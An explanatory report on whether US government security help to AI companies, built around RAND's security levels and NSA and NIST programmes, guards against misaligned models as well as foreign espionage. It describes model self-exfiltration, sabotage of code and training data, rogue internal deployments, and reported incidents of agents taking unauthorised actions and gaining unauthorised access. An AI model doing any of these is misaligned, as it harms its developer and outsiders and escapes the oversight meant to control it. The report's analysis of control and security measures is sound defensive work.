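# State security assistance to AI companies: protection against espionage and against misaligned models

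## The claim, its steps and the terms it needs

When an AI company spends billions of dollars training a model, it produces a very large file of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so foreign intelligence services have an obvious interest in the file. Governments, especially the US government, have therefore begun to help companies like OpenAI and Anthropic guard it.

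Suppose a foreign agent takes a job at one of these companies and copies the weights to a server abroad. Suppose instead that a model with access to the company's machines, which it needs to write the company's software, copies the same file to the same server without being told to. The company loses the same thing in both cases, but only the spy has an employer whom investigators can name and a past that a background check might have turned up.

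State security assistance means the money, intelligence, expertise, vetting, testing and guidance that government bodies give AI developers to protect their systems. The claim is that this assistance helps companies defend against espionage but not against misaligned models, and that defences against misaligned models may go unfunded as a result.

### The terms

Exfiltration is moving data out of a protected network without permission, as a spy does when stealing a copy of a model's weights. When a model does this with its own weights, it is called self-exfiltration. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies that use their newest models in-house before release, groups both as cases in which "a rogue human or AI" makes and distributes an unauthorised copy.

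A misaligned model has aims or takes actions that depart from what its developers and operators intended. For example, a coding model is misaligned in a small way if it disables a failing test instead of fixing the fault as instructed. Sabotage means deliberately spoiling work one has been given. Delaney and colleagues mention a model that poisons the training data it helps produce for its successors.

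A rogue internal deployment is a model running on its developer's own computers outside the developer's supervision. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) write malware that gets into the developer's infrastructure, and harmful capabilities then grow on the developer's servers. Security that monitors only what leaves the developer's systems will miss this, because nothing leaves them.

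AI control is the research and measures that aim to keep a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. It assumes that alignment work, which tries to give the model the right aims, may have failed. In the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, director of the research group Palisade, described control as what a developer needs when it is unsure of a model but still wants useful work from it. For instance, a company practises control when it lets a model write code but has an older, more trusted model read every change before the code runs.

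### Four steps, and what would test them

The claim is a chain, and any one of its links can break while the others hold.

1. State security assistance aims at foreign adversaries. Programmes whose mission statements, threat models and budgets concern foreign services and little else would bear this out. Public money or staff for stopping a model that no outsider directs would count against it.
2. Restraining a company's own model lies outside the agencies' missions. A charter that confined an agency to human or foreign attackers would be good evidence for this, and so would a case in which an agency turned away a company that had asked for such help. One official programme on models that act without instruction would refute the step in its strict form, though the size of the programme would still matter.
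3. Nobody else will pay enough for it. "Enough" needs a yardstick, which makes this the hardest step to test. Known and affordable control measures that companies have left on the shelf would support it. Well-staffed control teams inside the companies would tell against it, as would laws with real penalties or large private grants.
4. Control researchers should therefore give priority to the defences that state help leaves out. This is advice, and it can be bad advice even if the first three steps are true.

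The fourth step depends on carry-over, the share of spending on defence against espionage that also restrains a misaligned model. If carry-over is high, the state is funding control without intending to, and researchers don't need to work on that part. If it is low, the gap is real and the advice holds, provided that more research would help to close the gap.

### Why companies buy too little defence against states

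The third step uses an economic argument that people first made about espionage. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make it in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda that draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 specialists. They argue that each further layer of protection costs the company much more than the one before, while much of the benefit, a lower risk to national security, goes to everybody else.

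Suppose a defence costs C and lowers the chance of a theft by p. If a theft happened, the company would lose L and everyone else would lose M. The company gains from the defence only if p × L is greater than C, but society as a whole gains whenever p × (L + M) is greater than C. A defence that meets only the second condition is worth having, but no company will buy it on commercial grounds.

In an invented example, the defence costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of theft by ten percentage points. A theft would cost the company $5 billion and other people $45 billion. The company declines the defence because it can expect to save only $0.5 billion, although all parties together could expect to save $5 billion. The company would have to bear at least a fifth of the total loss for the purchase to pay for itself, and it bears a tenth.

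People outside the company may well bear a large share of the harm from a theft, because a thief can remove the model's safeguards. Ladish's group removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released, for a few hundred dollars. Someone who stole a far stronger model could do the same and use it to harm people who had never dealt with the company that made it.

Competition also discourages AI companies from investing in security. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, observe that security slows development, and that a company which expects its rivals to skimp on it has a reason to skimp too. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a forum essay, argues that many people in the field badly underestimate how much state-proof security would slow research. In early 2024, Ladish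 guessed that such security would cost a third of an AI company's budget and called the result a "tragedy of the commons", but admitted to having no well-calibrated estimate.

A company also cannot buy some of what it would need, including the counterintelligence support and sites with classified protections that Gekker and colleagues list. They estimate that reaching the highest of RAND's security levels, which is meant to stop the most capable states, would take at least five years and require the active support of national security agencies.

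Mitch and colleagues present the opposing case fairly. AI companies already want to protect their intellectual property and reputations. They have money and skilled staff, and several have published security frameworks that promise stronger safeguards as their models improve. Ladish concedes much of this, saying that commercial incentives might get a company to the third of RAND's five security levels, and some companies to the fourth. The remaining disagreement is about the highest levels.

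Nobody in this debate has measured the shortfall. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees' accounts of lax practice, and industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, where overseers imposed security rules because they believed market forces would not suffice. Those precedents are evidence only of what the overseers believed. *AI Security Priorities* has twelve authors, three of whom work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments to AI companies, and it discloses that its recommendations could enlarge the firm's market. That interest does not undermine the logic of the argument, but claims about the size of the shortfall deserve more caution.

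### Does the same reasoning hold for a misaligned model?

The case for state assistance against espionage applies only in part to misaligned models, because a misaligned model often harms its owner first. The company's own loss, L in the algebra, is therefore larger than it is with espionage. A model that spoils code or research wastes the money of the company that runs it, and a rogue internal deployment uses up that company's computing power. A government does not need to subsidise a company to stop its own models from damaging its products.

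The incentive weakens where the damage is slow or hard to see. Delaney and colleagues warn that tampering with the training of later models could compound over time and escape detection, and a company will not spend much to prevent a loss it does not know about. The incentive is especially weak for sabotage of safety research, because the product may sell as well as before and the harm may come later and to other people. Self-exfiltration divides the loss roughly as theft does. The owner loses exclusive control of the model, and everyone else is exposed to a copy that no one supervises.

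Outsiders have already suffered some of this harm. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, and about half reached an outside party, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive at a security company. The causes varied, and Anthropic mainly blamed faults in its test set-up and operations. Who bears the harm depends less on the cause than on whether the victim is outside the company. Still, an agent's misdeed is easier to trace to the company that ran it than a crime committed with stolen weights is, so the company bears some of the harm itself through embarrassment and lost customers.

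The point about things that only a state can supply mostly does not apply to misaligned models, since a company needs no counterintelligence service to limit a model's permissions or record what it does. Gekker and colleagues note that a developer running its own models in-house controls more of the machinery than an ordinary data-centre customer and has fewer privacy concerns, so it can use methods that would be impractical elsewhere, such as inspecting network traffic. The point about competition still applies in full, because a check that slows the agent also slows the company, and rivals may do without it.

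The law already pushes companies to spend something on managing these risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades its oversight. The European Union's code of practice asks its signatories to guard against insider threats (harm by those with authorised access), which expressly include self-exfiltration and sabotage by models. Delaney and colleagues note that the two American laws set no minimum standard for a company's plan and that the code applies only to those who sign it. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that company leaders have also signed voluntary commitments on internal evaluations, outside audits and board oversight.

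The economic case for spending public money on protection against common, visible failures of misaligned models is weaker than the case for protection against espionage. The case is about as strong for rare failures that do great harm outside the company.

### What a state can offer

Mitch and colleagues propose that government help with standards, shared intelligence, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and staff vetting. Gekker and colleagues add secure computing sites, joint research and direct funding. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, proposes treating security spending as a strategic co-investment by the government, and no longer as a regulatory burden on the companies. Some of these forms of help would work much better than others against a misaligned model.

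| Form of help | What the government supplies | Likely use against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Warnings about the methods and targets of foreign services | Small, unless agencies also collect and pass on reports of model incidents |
| Vetting | Checks on employees' finances, foreign contacts and travel | None on the model itself |
| Testing | Attempts to break into a company; evaluations of its models | Good if testers start inside the network with the model's own permissions, poor if they start outside |
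| Grants and shared facilities | Research money, secure data centres | Direct when the money goes to control research; a secure site hinders copying out but does little about sabotage |
| Guidance | Standards and recommended practices | Direct wherever the drafters count the model among the threats, though companies may ignore it |

Two of the American bodies that give this help changed their names in 2026. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in official communications. The order, which appears in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the existing legal definition of AI for the new term, so the technology in question is the same. (Among researchers "superintelligence" usually means something else, a hypothetical intellect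 beyond human abilities.)

The National Security Agency (NSA) handles electronic intelligence and protects government networks. Its AI Security Center is now the *Super Intelligence Security Center*. The Commerce Department's testing centre, part of the standards agency NIST, is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST (2025) announced the centre's earlier change from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some federal agencies still wrote "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

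### Who has argued what

The best-supported of the four steps is that state help is aimed at foreign adversaries, and much of the evidence comes from people who approve of it. Arnold argues for military-grade protection mainly because of Chinese espionage, but also mentions control and alignment among the dangers. The NSA justifies its centre by pointing to adversaries who are testing tools against American AI systems. It first defines the field broadly, as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which could include a misbehaving model, but its next sentence narrows the definition to digital attacks, thefts and damage.

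NIST gives CAISI the task of evaluating AI capabilities that threaten national security, such as skill at cyberattacks or help with biological and chemical weapons. The centre is also to look for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems. Its listed tasks do not include looking for misalignment in American companies' own models, though a general duty to improve the security of AI systems might cover it. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two dangers, placing loss of control under malfunctions and cyberattacks under malicious use.

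In its strict form, the second step is already false. On 16 October 2026 NIST, NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA jointly published practices for dealing with agents that take "significant uninstructed actions". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies' definition excludes actions that an adversary prompted, so it covers the model's own departures from its task. Whether the agencies will commit money and staff to the guidance is a separate question.

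Ladish and Gekker and colleagues argue that nobody but the state will pay enough, and Mitch and colleagues present this argument as one side of a debate. All of them apply it to theft by states. Extending it to misaligned models is a further step and faces the difficulties described above.

None of these authors draws the fourth conclusion. Gekker and colleagues come nearest, since they describe state help against foreign attackers and explain why the market falls short. They also score possible projects partly by how little others are already doing, which is the kind of reasoning the fourth step needs. But they write that the "vast majority" of work on the problem of an attacker turning an AI system against the infrastructure that hosts it would also help if no one were directing the model. This counts against the fourth step, because it means they expect high carry-over for at least that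 line of work.

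## The RAND security levels: what defences against foreign theft do to a misaligned model

How much carry-over there is depends on which defences a company buys, and most discussion of those defences uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by RAND (2024). The scale has five security levels, one for each class of attacker:

- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop professional hackers who are looking for an easy target.
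- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees.
- SL4 should stop the ordinary operations of states with strong hacking services.
- SL5 should stop the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies, six government security specialists and two specialists in insider threats. They listed 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, from deceiving an employee to a military takeover, and estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each. For example, according to RAND's press release (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs the model, while the most capable state would have more than 80%. These figures are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks.

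An attacker at the third level may already have a pass and a password, so guarding the outer boundary is not enough. At this level RAND recommended copy-resistant interfaces, which let employees run a model without reading out the file of weights. This is practical because most work with the weights does not require free access to the file. As first steps, several of them aimed at insiders, RAND recommended that companies keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cut the number of people with access, run an insider-threat programme and pay outsiders to attack their systems. In 2024 none of these measures was in wide use, although RAND thought a company could manage all of them within a year.

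At the highest security level, a company isolates the network that holds the weights, and some of the other measures on the list are not yet feasible. Isolation conflicts with the business, because customers need constant access to the models over the internet. The study treats this need as a limit on how far a company can cut a model off.

The RAND study covered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It left out protection against tampering and against misuse through legitimate channels, though it called both important. A company could therefore reach the fifth level and still have no defence against a model that sabotages the company's research. The criteria for including attacks also favoured human attackers. An attack was included if someone had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not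 public. In 2024, there was little record of models carrying out attacks on their own.

### How the leading companies score

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below the third level. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the newspaper cited security assessments and two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has researched how well the two companies protect themselves, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

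Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, that countering advanced state attackers would take more investment, and that companies and governments had to work together on it. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli report, says that OpenAI gave no immediate answer, but the Greek news site Protothema carries a reply in which OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies these outlets published.

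The rating of "slightly below level three" is somebody's judgement rather than a certification, because RAND offered the levels as guidelines and warned against using them as a compliance regime. But it agrees with what Anthropic had already admitted. Gupta recounts that in a risk report in August, Anthropic said its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods. The company did not think any leading developer had reached the necessary level.

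The part about insiders is directly relevant to misaligned models because a model that writes a company's software starts inside the network with working credentials, as an employee does. If the company cannot be sure it could stop a skilled employee from copying the weights, it has reason to doubt it could stop a skilled model.

Anthropic also falls short of what it recommends to others. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry and recommends protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. He thinks the company should be trying very hard to meet any standard it wants everyone to meet.

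To get closer, Anthropic has since delayed training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

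This counts against the third step of the claim, that only the state will pay enough, because a company accepted a commercial loss that no law required and spent part of the proceeds on alignment and monitoring. One company's delay does not show that the others will follow. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that such choices spread, because careful companies attract recruits and their rivals then copy them, but he also concedes that competition to cut corners is very real and asks for legislation.

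### Why the fifth level is beyond a company's reach

People who had worked on RAND's scale set out the most detailed plan for reaching SL5 in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. They propose a two- to three-year national programme covering hardware, software, personnel, facilities and shared security operations. They say no existing site can both make full use of the newest models and defend them against a determined operation by a leading state.

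Cost is one reason to involve the government. The essay estimates that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. Small pilot sites would come first, running models but not training new ones.

Several other reasons for state assistance have little to do with money. The government has techniques for making hardware resist tampering, some of which it has declined to share. Thorough screening of employees may need exceptions to employment law, for which the nuclear industry offers a precedent. IFP also wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to test the most important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with methods that commercial testers cannot reproduce. Rosen also cites access to classified threat assessments.

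The plan aims to have the tools ready so that the country could raise security quickly if a model turned out to be strategically important. Despite the plan's scale, companies would not have to adopt all the tools at once, and the essay argues that developing them does not in itself slow AI research.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies could do a lot more and that someone should require them to. The choice between helping companies and compelling them also matters for misaligned models. An intelligence agency can offer only the help that its mission allows, whereas a legislature can write rules for AI companies that also cover threats from the model itself.

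### The measures one by one

Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* distinguishes harms that require a model to break a definite rule, for example that the weights never leave the company's servers or that a monitor watches every agent, from sabotage, which a model can carry out without breaking any rule, simply by doing its assigned work badly. Because security measures exist to enforce rules, they will probably help against self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment but do little about sabotage.

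**Limits on outbound data.** The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which RAND considers an advantage for defenders because the theft of such a large file is easier to notice and prevent. A company can use this advantage by capping how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights.

If a hypothetical model's weights fill 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes) and outbound data is capped at 10 gigabytes a day, a spy or the model itself would need at least 200 days to copy them out. Over an uncapped connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, either could do it in about 27 minutes.

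The delay gives the company time to notice the transfer. If monitoring has a 1% chance of catching it on any given day, and the days are independent, the chance that it stays hidden for all 200 days is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the daily chance of detection is 2%, the chance that it stays hidden falls to about 2%.

The cap also restricts legitimate traffic. Ten gigabytes holds roughly 1.7 billion English words, which is probably plenty for a research cluster but may be too little for a site that answers hundreds of millions of customers. If the cap is raised to 1,000 gigabytes a day for that site, the copying time falls to two days. A strict cap is therefore most practical on machines that do not serve the public, where a company's newest, unreleased models often run.

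The same cap does nothing against sabotage or a rogue internal deployment, since neither has to send anything out of the data centre.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) offers direct evidence that defences against theft also apply to misaligned models. In April the company began a security drive that took priority over other work, including research where necessary, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. As one result, its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. The company says it needs strong security partly to prevent the theft of weights and partly because its own models might hack their way out.

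Limiting how many employees can reach the weights leaves a foreign service fewer people to bribe or deceive. It restrains a misaligned model only if the company also limits access for software accounts, because an AI agent works through those. Anthropic reduced the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. Such a reduction should also make a rogue internal deployment harder, since fewer accounts can load the weights onto a machine. It does little to prevent sabotage, because an agent must still be able to change the code that the company has asked it to write.

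Cutting access can also hinder oversight. Protothema reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, supports giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems, but each evaluator is another person a spy could approach. Copy-resistant interfaces ease this conflict because they let evaluators test a model without being able to read its weights.

**Confidential computing** keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor. The hardware can also withhold the key until it has checked that the machine is running approved software. A person or a model that copies the encrypted file without the key gets nothing useful.

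The technique also prevents rogue internal deployments if the approved software includes the monitoring system, because the weights will then run only under supervision. A company that designed the check purely to stop thieves may have left the monitoring out. Adding it would probably take little work compared with building the rest of the system, so a small change to the specification could make this defence against theft considerably more effective against a misaligned model. The technique does not prevent sabotage, because a model can do bad work on an approved machine.

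**Hardware security** covers tamper-resistant chips, shielding against stray signals, and checks on who made each component. Most of these measures protect against people who can touch or get near the equipment, or who handled it on its way to the data centre. They help against a misaligned model only indirectly, because confidential computing and hardware-enforced limits on outbound data are only as trustworthy as the chips they rely on.

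Background checks might screen out an employee who would help a model escape, but such employees are a small part of the danger.

Physical security measures such as guards and searches stop people from carrying storage drives out of a building. A model cannot carry anything out without a human accomplice, and fortifying the building does not make it harder for the model to sabotage work or run unsupervised.

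The SL5 plan from IFP also proposes hardening software, which works better against misaligned models than the other types of defence do. The defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure code and to prove mathematically that programs behave as specified. This work would remove flaws that either a spy or a model could exploit.

| Measure | Self-exfiltration | Sabotage | Rogue internal deployment |
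|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outbound data | Strong | None | None |
| Fewer people with access | Strong if software accounts lose access too | Slight | Moderate |
| Confidential computing | Strong | None | Strong if the approved software includes monitoring |
| Hardware security | Indirect | None | Indirect |
| Personnel vetting | Almost none | None | Almost none |
| Physical security | Almost none | None | None |
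| Software hardening | Moderate | Slight | Moderate |

These ratings are based on how each measure works, not on trials, and a company's choices could change several of them. The low ratings for sabotage are the least likely to be wrong, because none of the measures involves checking whether the model has done its work properly.

Redwood Research argues in an essay that a rogue internal deployment can be worse than self-exfiltration, because the model would have far more computing power and could interfere with the company's other work. If that is right, defences against theft help most against the lesser danger. Redwood nevertheless considers ordinary security quite useful for many of the problems the essay ranks, and expects specialised control measures to add a great deal at fairly low cost.

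Anthropic describes several such measures. An automated reviewer checks changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. Monitors check records of internal agents' actions. In Anthropic's riskier tests, a classifier (a model trained to sort inputs into categories) detects attempts to break out, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic would have had little reason to build this last system if it were worried only about foreign spies.

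Anthropic also reports that its models gained unauthorised access to real computers during an outside partner's tests, on systems where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. It says that the incidents did not involve its internal security, and that it had overlooked evaluations in its security drive, especially those run by third parties. A company can secure the systems that store a model's weights, and the model can still do harm from someone else's computers.

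Defences against theft probably also differ by security level in how well they restrain a misaligned model. A company can cap traffic and cut accounts by itself, and those measures restrain a model well. Much of what companies need from the state is vetting, guarded sites and shielded hardware, which hardly restrain a model at all. Isolated networks and verified software are exceptions, since they belong to the higher security levels and would hinder a model too. The claim that defences against theft do little against a misaligned model is therefore more accurate for what the government would add than for security spending as a whole.

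### Secrets smaller than a model

A company's methods are also worth stealing. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the RAND scale to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. They note that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A thief who obtained the methods could therefore save years of work.

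Five insight security levels cover a company's methods. They supplement the levels for weights and use the same five classes of attacker. A company may aim for different levels on the two scales, for instance the fourth for its weights and the second for its methods. The third insight level requires formal classification of data, divided networks and an insider-threat programme, and a company could probably reach it while remaining recognisably a company. The fourth and fifth levels add shielded rooms, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help.

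Methods are hard to protect because they are small and people carry them in their heads. A one-page description takes up about 3 kilobytes, so the 10-gigabyte allowance in the earlier example would hold more than three million such pages. An outbound limit that delays the theft of weights by 200 days therefore doesn't protect methods from either a spy or a model. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human spying and exploiting weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. They also consider careless talk by employees a major risk, and most remedies for this don't apply to a model.

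Their main principle, compartmentalisation, does apply to misaligned models. Each person and each system gets only the information that the task requires. An agent that can open only one project's files cannot leak another project's methods, and it has less to sabotage. Companies give up a lot by restricting agents this way, because they want agents that can work across all their research. Compartmentalisation also leaves fewer people with a complete picture, and an employee who knows only one compartment may not recognise a computing job that nobody ordered.

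### Whether later plans count the model among the attackers

IFP's plan for SL5 does not count the model itself among the threats. If it did, the claim would be much weaker. The attackers in the plan are foreign states, less well-funded groups that AI makes more dangerous, and rogue employees. The plan also discusses sabotage, but only by an enemy, such as a foreign state that plants a backdoor for use in wartime. It describes the model as something to protect or as a tool an attacker could use. Even the proposed test exercises with insiders' credentials are meant to check defences against disloyal staff.

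The plan's omission of misaligned models matters less than it might, because several of its measures would hinder such a model even if nobody intended them to. The omission would have practical effects where designers have a choice, such as whether to require monitoring in approved software. A team that considered only thieves would have no reason to require it.

Other work also considers threats from the model itself. As the previous section described, Gekker and colleagues expect most research on one kind of attack through an AI system to help equally when nobody is directing the model. Anthropic goes further and names its own models as a threat in the same sentence as the theft of weights. Companies like Anthropic would help to design and run any SL5 site, so they could well get the specification to cover threats from the model even if the government's plan leaves them out.

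Protection against theft also depends on whether companies can trust their models, because models now help build that protection. Mathur reports that Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own, and Claude is speeding up the work. Redwood Research points out that sabotage of security work makes other security failures more likely. A foreign intelligence service could enter through a flaw that a misaligned model had left in the new code, so even an agency that cares only about espionage has a reason to fund checks on model-written code.

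## The National Security Agency's help to AI companies

Much of the protection that an AI company cannot buy would have to come from the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA breaks into foreign networks as part of its work, so it knows the methods of hostile services better than most private security firms. General Paul Nakasone, then its director, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023. The centre, since renamed, is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies.

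Nakasone wanted the centre to draw on foreign intelligence as it helped to write good practices, tests and risk frameworks for AI. This work was meant mainly to benefit the government's national security systems and the companies that supply the military. He also wanted the centre to help stop foreign actors from stealing American AI.

The centre mostly offers companies advice and information. Its first guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), recommended hardening the interfaces that give access to model weights and storing the weights in a separate, tightly restricted zone. Both measures would make it harder for a spy to steal the weights or for a model to copy them out. The Collaboration Center also gives defence contractors free services, including a filter that blocks connections to known malicious web addresses. An AI company that sells to the Pentagon can qualify. The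 filter would do little against self-exfiltration, because a model could send its weights to an ordinary file-hosting service that the filter doesn't block.

### Whether "doing" the wrong thing needs an attacker

To explain why it launched the centre, the NSA wrote that adversaries were seeking "a military and economic advantage" by attacking American AI. The reference to economic advantage means that the centre's concerns include the copying of commercial products. Its definition of AI security, protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", does not mention adversaries.

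Each of the three verbs matches a type of attack that security researchers have studied for years. An attacker can corrupt the training data to make a model learn the wrong thing, feed it deceptive input to make it do the wrong thing, or question it until it reveals something secret. On this reading, "doing" refers to a model that somebody has tricked.

But the word applies equally well to a coding agent that deletes a customer's database without being asked. The definition's next sentence is narrower, covering digital attacks, theft and damage, but it can still be read to include such cases, since damage can happen without an attacker. The NSA has also acted on the broader reading at least once, by co-signing the October 2026 practices for agents that act without instruction. The definition therefore allows the centre to work on misaligned models but does not require it to, since the agency's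 duties come from its legal missions.

### What the law ties to foreign actors

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, is the main charter of the American intelligence agencies. Under it, the NSA collects and distributes signals intelligence "for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence purposes". Foreign intelligence means information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations and persons, or of international terrorists. Counterintelligence includes protection against espionage and sabotage, but only when they are committed on behalf of a foreign power, organisation or person, or of terrorists. Sabotage of a company's code by its own model, acting without outside direction, falls outside both definitions.

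The agency's other mission is limited instead by the type of system it protects. National Security Directive 42, from 1990, made the NSA's director the national manager for the security of national security systems. Federal law (section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code) defines these as systems that an agency, or a contractor on its behalf, uses for purposes such as intelligence, military command or weapons, or that hold classified information. The same section defines information security as protection from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, and the definition does not depend on who causes the harm or why.

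The protective mission thus depends on whose system is in danger, regardless of who or what endangers it. The NSA has clear authority to help if a model on a classified military network starts deleting files on its own initiative, but it has no such responsibility if the model does this on its developer's research cluster, unless the cluster also handles the government's sensitive work.

The second step of the claim, that restraining a company's own model lies outside the agencies' missions, is therefore partly right. It is true of the NSA's intelligence work and of most of a company's private computers, but not of models that the government itself uses on sensitive systems. The executive order also allows intelligence agencies to lend technical knowledge and expert staff to other departments, so if the Commerce Department ran a programme on misaligned models, the NSA could support it.

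### Classified intelligence as a form of help

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which foreign hackers discuss a flaw in an AI company's software. Its analysts must first judge whether a warning would expose their source. They can then brief a company employee who holds a security clearance, or remove everything that shows how they learned of the flaw and send the company an unclassified notice. The company repairs the flaw and searches its records for signs that the hackers got in. It would have been unlikely to get this warning otherwise, because private firms are not allowed to intercept foreign communications.

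Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, told Defense One (2026) that the country has to rethink counterintelligence because government alone no longer "holds the keys". Companies now own much of what foreign intelligence services want, but government agencies still have most of the knowledge about those services. Sharing classified intelligence is one way to give companies that knowledge.

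When a model is misaligned, the evidence is in the company's own logs. A model preparing to copy its weights has no foreign handler whose messages the NSA could intercept. The NSA also cannot freely read the company's logs, because most corporations founded in the United States count as "United States persons" under the executive order, and strict rules protect them from surveillance by US intelligence agencies.

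A government can still help by collecting incident reports from companies and sharing the lessons with their competitors. Aviation authorities do something similar with accidents. The work requires trust and technical skill but no power to spy on foreigners, so an intelligence agency has no special advantage.

### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

The clearest public example of the NSA's help concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a very large number of prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The stronger model's weights never leave its owner's servers. AI companies often distil their own models into smaller ones, but the leading American companies forbid customers to use distillation to build competing products.

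On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The models included versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

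According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies got around regional restrictions through "transfer stations", grey-market services that pass on requests and hide their origin. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. If an American company blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

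Such campaigns are hard to detect because each account can look ordinary. According to figures Anthropic gave in February, reported by Lawfare, 24,000 fraudulent accounts had 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 each. Spread evenly over three months, for instance, that would be about seven a day, which is normal for a paying customer. A company has to connect the accounts to notice the campaign, and it cannot see the requests sent to its competitors.

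Some details of the accusation are doubtful. The agencies say that DeepSeek used several American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. They include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among these, but those models came out in August and September 2025, and R1 had appeared in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions, but then the agencies' dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download and adapt. These problems weaken particular items more than the general charge, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each reported distillation attacks on their models in February.

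#### What the agencies asked developers to do

The agencies asked American developers to take three immediate actions:

- **Detect the campaigns.** Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs, which include use around the clock without idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and groups of accounts that act in step.
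- **Make the answers less useful for training.** A company can vary its responses, show less of the model's reasoning or move suspects to a weaker model without telling them. It can also add controlled noise to the outputs, at some cost in accuracy.
- **Share what they find.** Developers, cloud providers and resellers would compare network addresses, query volumes and timing, so that they can recognise one campaign spread over several services.

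Almost none of this advice helps restrain a misaligned model, because it concerns outsiders who send in requests. Its warning signs would not work for monitoring a company's own agents. Activity at all hours, which is suspicious in an account that supposedly belongs to one person, is normal for an agent. To catch a misbehaving agent, the company has to examine what the agent does, because its volume of work is weak evidence of misbehavior.

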